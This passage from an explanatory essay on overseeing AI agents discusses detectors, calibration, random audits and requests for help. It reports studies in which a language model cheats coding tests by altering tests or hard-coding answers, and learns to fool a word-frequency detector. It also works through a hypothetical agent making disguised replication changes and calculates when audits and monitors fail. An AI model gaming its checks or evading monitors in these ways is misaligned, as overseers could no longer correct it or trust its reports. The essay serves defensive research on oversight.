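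The bound also weakens over several steps. If the agent quantilizes separately when it pauses the backup, moves the database and wipes the old machine, a factor of ten at each step can make the combination up to 1,000 times as likely as it is under the trusted source. Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but then the trusted source has to supply whole plans. In an unfamiliar situation, there may be no source worth trusting. MONA limits the agent's foresight instead, but it also has trouble with steps that look good individually.

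### Recalibrating as the agent changes

An estimator that was accurate for last month's agent may be wrong for this month's, even if the estimator hasn't changed. Conformal methods, which use past errors to calculate a margin with a guarantee, illustrate why.

The engineer sets aside 99 actions whose true value she has since learned, computes the overseer's error on each, and uses the 90th smallest error as the margin. If the next action comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the margin at least 90 percent of the time. This works even if the overseer's model is poor, though the margin will then be wide.

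The 90 percent is an average over all actions, so it can hold even when the margin is too small for every action of one kind. Suppose 95 percent of the agent's actions are log clean-ups, which the overseer misjudges by less than an hour, and 5 percent are replication changes, which it misjudges by 29 hours. A one-hour margin covers 95 percent of the actions but none of the replication changes. If training then makes replication changes half of all actions, the same margin covers only 50 percent.

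*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) applies conformal calibration to agents that learn to control simulated robots from fixed records. The method divides an ensemble's disagreement by a margin from held-out records, so that results are comparable between tasks. Upadhyay says the guarantee holds at the time of calibration but not throughout training, and that it does not apply to each situation separately. The method recomputes the margin periodically because the ensemble keeps changing, but the held-out records still come from the earlier policies.

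The margin can also miss errors that successive predictions share, because the method compares each prediction with the reward that followed plus the discounted next prediction. With a discount factor of 0.99, two successive predictions that are both 50 too high add only 0.5 to the difference.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 over nine tasks, against 81.6 for the method it extends, but methods with heavier ensembles reached 92.9. In a separate test on one hopping task, removing the calibration reduced the score from 59.3 to 16.1. The size of this effect is uncertain because the test used a single run per setting, and the full method scored 101.6 on the same task in the main results.

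Recalibration is more useful when the data come from the current agent. In the earlier example, each round of training raised the odds of choosing the disguised replication change by 40 percent, starting from one in 1,000. After five rounds, a random sample of 100 actions has a 42 percent chance of including at least one such change. After ten rounds, the chance is 94 percent, although the agent makes this choice only about once in 36 times. A developer who labels 100 actions every ten rounds would probably see the problem well before the agent makes this choice most of the time.

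Seeing a harmful action is enough to correct a blind spot only if whoever labels the action recognises the harm. Broken backups, for example, may go unnoticed until somebody needs them. Retraining an estimator on its own verdicts adds no new information. Correcting one blind spot can also make another the agent's best remaining option, so the labelling has to continue. If a careful check takes half an hour, 100 labels take 50 hours of engineers' work.

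### Keeping some detectors out of the reward

A developer can use two detectors, one that affects the reward and one that serves only to stop a run or prompt a closer look. Training then doesn't directly reward actions that fool the second detector.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence both for training on a detector and for keeping one out of training. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight λ times a detector's score between 0 and 1. The detector uses the model's internal activity as it writes to detect shortcuts such as altering the tests or hard-coding the expected answers. The table shows results on held-out problems from one of their training settings.

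| Weight λ of the penalty | Share of passing solutions that cheated | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

A strong penalty nearly eliminated cheating and more than tripled honest passes, though not all of those passes were correct solutions. Under strong penalties, 16 to 17 percent of attempts passed honestly and also passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 3 to 6 percent without a penalty.

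A detector based on word frequencies failed when used as the penalty. At first it had a 96 percent chance of rating a shortcut as more suspicious than an honest solution, but after 240 training steps that had fallen to 14 percent. Cheating returned to 46 percent of passing solutions. The word-frequency detector gave low scores to 339 of 344 shortcuts, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that cheating had almost disappeared. The internal-activity detector, which played no part in that run's reward, flagged 96 percent of the shortcuts.

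Training did not defeat every simple detector. One that combined the structure of the code and tests with the fixed values they contained still worked after 240 steps, and only 1.2 percent of passing solutions involved cheating. The model could probably change its wording easily, but any shortcut that alters a test leaves the altered test in place.

These experiments used one fairly small model for at most 360 steps, and the instructions told it to make the tests pass by any means necessary. The model took no shortcuts in 160 attempts with an early version of the instructions that did not mention them. The detectors looked for known kinds of cheating, so the results apply to novelty detectors only by analogy.

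Researchers disagree about whether to train on a detector's output. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes the worry that a model may learn to evade one monitor while continuing the behaviour, and notes that critics call such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". The forum post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares it to natural selection because training removes the bad behaviours the detector catches, further training creates new ones, and the undetected ones accumulate over many generations.

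Suppose each round of training creates 100 bad habits, the detector catches 90, and the penalty removes those. After ten rounds the agent has 100 bad habits, instead of the 1,000 it would have had without the penalty. But the detector catches none of the remaining 100, although it would have caught 900 of the 1,000.

Supporters of training against a detector point out that every reward is a proxy, and that leaving a known failure uncorrected also has drawbacks. They think such training may work even if the detector can be fooled, as long as the model learns to drop the bad behaviour more easily than to hide it. Some would keep the detector fixed during training, because a developer might then still be able to fit a new one to the finished model. Repeatedly refitting the detector during training might teach the model to organise its internal activity in ways that no such detector can read.

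Jiang and colleagues' results support training on a detector if the developer keeps a second detector out of the reward and uses it to check the outcome. Without the second detector, the successful run and the failed one could have looked much the same. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes instead evaluating a version of the model from before this kind of training. This can reveal problems the two versions share, but not those the later training introduced.

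A held-out detector can stop being an independent check even if it is never used in the reward. Suppose it misses a dangerous agent 5 percent of the time, and the developers discard each agent it flags and train another. If all the agents are dangerous and the misses are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 passes. By retraining until an agent passes, the developers are themselves searching for a blind spot in the detector. The remedy is to use the detector rarely and to change the training method after a failure instead of just trying again, which may mean giving up an otherwise finished agent.

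### Auditing routine actions at random

An overseer that sends only suspicious actions to a person never learns about the ones it wrongly considers routine. Random audits give a full examination to a fixed share of the actions the overseer considers routine, so an agent cannot avoid an audit by making an action look familiar.

Judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that the judges share, and Moya and colleagues prove a similar result for the whole record of a training run. They study agents that earn a reward when a verifier, an automatic check, accepts an answer. They compare a world in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. Any alarm based on that record must therefore go off equally often in both.

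They then tested audits on a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and a hint in the prompt gave the right values for those two and wrong values for the rest. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of answers, but only 2.2 percent were right. When an audit checked a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2 percent of all answers were right, close to the 97.2 percent reached when every accepted answer was audited.

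In a smaller experiment, simply penalizing the errors that audits had found made correct answers rarer at first, because the same parameters controlled both the errors and the correct answers. The researchers' correction removes the part of the penalty that would slow the growth in accepted answers, so probability moves from accepted errors to correct answers.

The task suited auditing because it had one main kind of error and the examples used to prepare the model contained as many accepted errors as correct answers. The audits were also always truthful. An overseer looking for rare and varied blind spots would learn much less from each audit.

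How much protection an audit rate gives depends on how many steps are harmful. If the engineer audits 5 percent of steps at random, the chance that she examines at least one step of a 20-step plan is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

But the 64 percent applies only if every one of the 20 steps would reveal the harm. If only one would, the chance that she examines it is 5 percent. If three would, the chance that she examines at least one of them is 14 percent.

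Audits can also deter gaming. Let g be the extra reward an agent earns by gaming the overseer instead of working honestly, if nobody catches it. Let L be how much less it earns than an honest agent if somebody does, and let p be the chance of being caught. Gaming pays less on average when

(1 − p)·g − p·L < 0

which rearranges to

p > g/(g + L)

In the server example, the disguised replication change scores 8 and clearing logs scores 4.5, so g is 3.5. With p at 5 percent, L must exceed 66.5, so an agent caught gaming must receive a reward below −62.

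The chance of being caught is the audit rate multiplied by the chance that the auditor recognises the problem. If the engineer recognises the harm in half the cases she examines, p falls to 2.5 percent and L must exceed 136.5. If she never recognises it, no penalty is large enough. The condition therefore assumes that a full examination reveals what the overseer missed. That seems reasonable when the overseer saw only a summary and the auditor runs a test restore of the backup, but less so when the auditor just spends more time reading the same summary.

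It also assumes that training responds to the average reward. The gaming earns 8 points in 19 cases out of 20, so a short training run may reinforce it many times before the first large penalty. Some training methods cap extreme rewards. If the lowest possible reward were −10, L would be 14.5 and the engineer would have to catch 19 percent of cases.

Similar reasoning applies to the penalties in the table of cheating rates. An undetected cheat earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0, so g is 1. If detection is all or nothing, a detected cheat earns 1 − λ, so L is λ − 1 and the required chance of detection is 1/λ. That is 10 percent for λ = 10, but for λ = 0.5 a cheat earns more than an honest failure even when detection is certain, which matches the very high rate of cheating at 0.5. At λ = 1, a detected cheat earns the same as an honest failure, but longer training still eliminated cheating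 on the held-out problems, perhaps because honest attempts sometimes succeed.

An audit after an action may come too late to prevent harm, so the engineer should review irreversible actions before the agent takes them. If the agent takes 1,000 routine actions a day and each audit takes ten minutes, auditing 5 percent of the actions requires more than eight hours of work a day.

### More information and requests for help

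Jiang and colleagues tested what an overseer can gain from more information by measuring how often different detectors rated a shortcut as more suspicious than an honest solution to the same problem. A detector that used 15 features of the code's structure did so 98.8 percent of the time when the model could edit the tests, but 50 percent of the time, which is chance level, when the model could not. Across both settings, a fuller set of features reached 98.5 percent and the internal-activity detector reached 98.7 percent. A combination that included both reached 99.7 percent, so each contained information the other lacked.

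An overseer could also use internal activity to stop some actions before the agent finishes writing them. Three quarters of the way through the model's final response, the detector already ranked 94.9 percent of pairs correctly, although the measurements used stored responses whose length was already known.

An overseer can also learn from the agent's written reasoning, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. But rewarding an agent for reasoning that looks harmless might teach it to omit the revealing parts. A developer who only reviews the reasoning, without training on it, loses a direct way to correct the agent but has more reason to trust what the agent writes.

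The agent could also ask for help when it is unsure. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a simple video game (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024). During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it. At any step it could ask for the next move from a mentor, a second agent trained on levels where the coin's position varied.

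The mentor's help improved performance, but the agent asked for it at the wrong time. When it asked because it was unsure which move to make, it usually did so at the right-hand wall, after missing the coin, and rarely when the coin appeared in an unfamiliar place. Trinh and colleagues then tried a novelty detector on the game's images and on the agent's internal representation of them. The detector did better with the internal representation, but neither version beat an agent that asked at random moments. Random requests often came early enough for the mentor to guide the agent to the coin.

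To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two further systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than random requests. The system that saw the raw image asked in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The system that saw only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1 percent of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4 percent when it was not, mostly near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers conclude that the agent's representation probably does not include the coin, since running right had always been enough. If so, an uncertainty estimator built on that representation cannot detect that the coin has moved.

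This result comes from one game and one training method, with a mentor that the agent could always ask without penalty. The success of random requests is still instructive because, like random audits, they do not depend on anyone recognising that a situation is unfamiliar.

Training can also discourage an agent from asking. If the agent earns 8 points for making the disguised replication change without asking, and nothing when it asks and the engineer refuses, it learns not to ask. Rewarding every request would flood the engineer with questions. A developer could instead have the agent state how likely the engineer is to consider a request justified, and reward it for accuracy. This makes groundless requests less attractive, but it trains the agent to predict the engineer's judgement, including her mistakes.

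### The price of caution

Most alarms are false when danger is rare, even if the detector is very good. The combined detector of Jiang and colleagues catches 99 percent of shortcuts and flags 1 percent of honest solutions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a detector with the same error rates would raise about ten false alarms for each real one. An engineer who has dismissed ten alarms in a row may look less carefully at the next and miss a real problem.

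Every alarm that needs a person causes a delay. An agent that pauses at 2 a.m. may wait until 8 a.m. for someone to respond, and a nearly full disk may fill up in the meantime. The overseer therefore has to weigh the harm from waiting against the harm from acting, since an unfamiliar action is sometimes the only way to handle a new kind of emergency.

More caution can also greatly reduce an agent's performance on one task while barely affecting another. Upadhyay raised the weight on the ensemble's disagreement from 0 to 1 in single runs on simulated robots. The score fell from 82.5 to 77.4 on a walking task, but from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping task. A developer who tested the setting only on the walking task would have missed the much larger drop on the hopping task.

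When an overseer rejects good ideas because they are new, their value is lost, and this loss is the hardest to measure. Suppose the agent proposes a storage tool that would save 40 hours if it works and waste 20 if it fails, and the engineer gives it a 30 percent chance of working. Its expected value is −2 hours, so she refuses. Nobody then learns whether it works, and the tool is just as unfamiliar the next time the agent proposes it.

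A trial on a test machine could change this. If it takes 3 hours and reliably shows whether the tool works, the expected value becomes 0.3 × 40 − 3 = 9 hours, because the engineer adopts the tool only if the trial succeeds. Some actions can't be tried safely, for instance because the harm appears only at full scale or after several months. The overseer then has to choose between missing a possible improvement and taking a risk it cannot estimate well.
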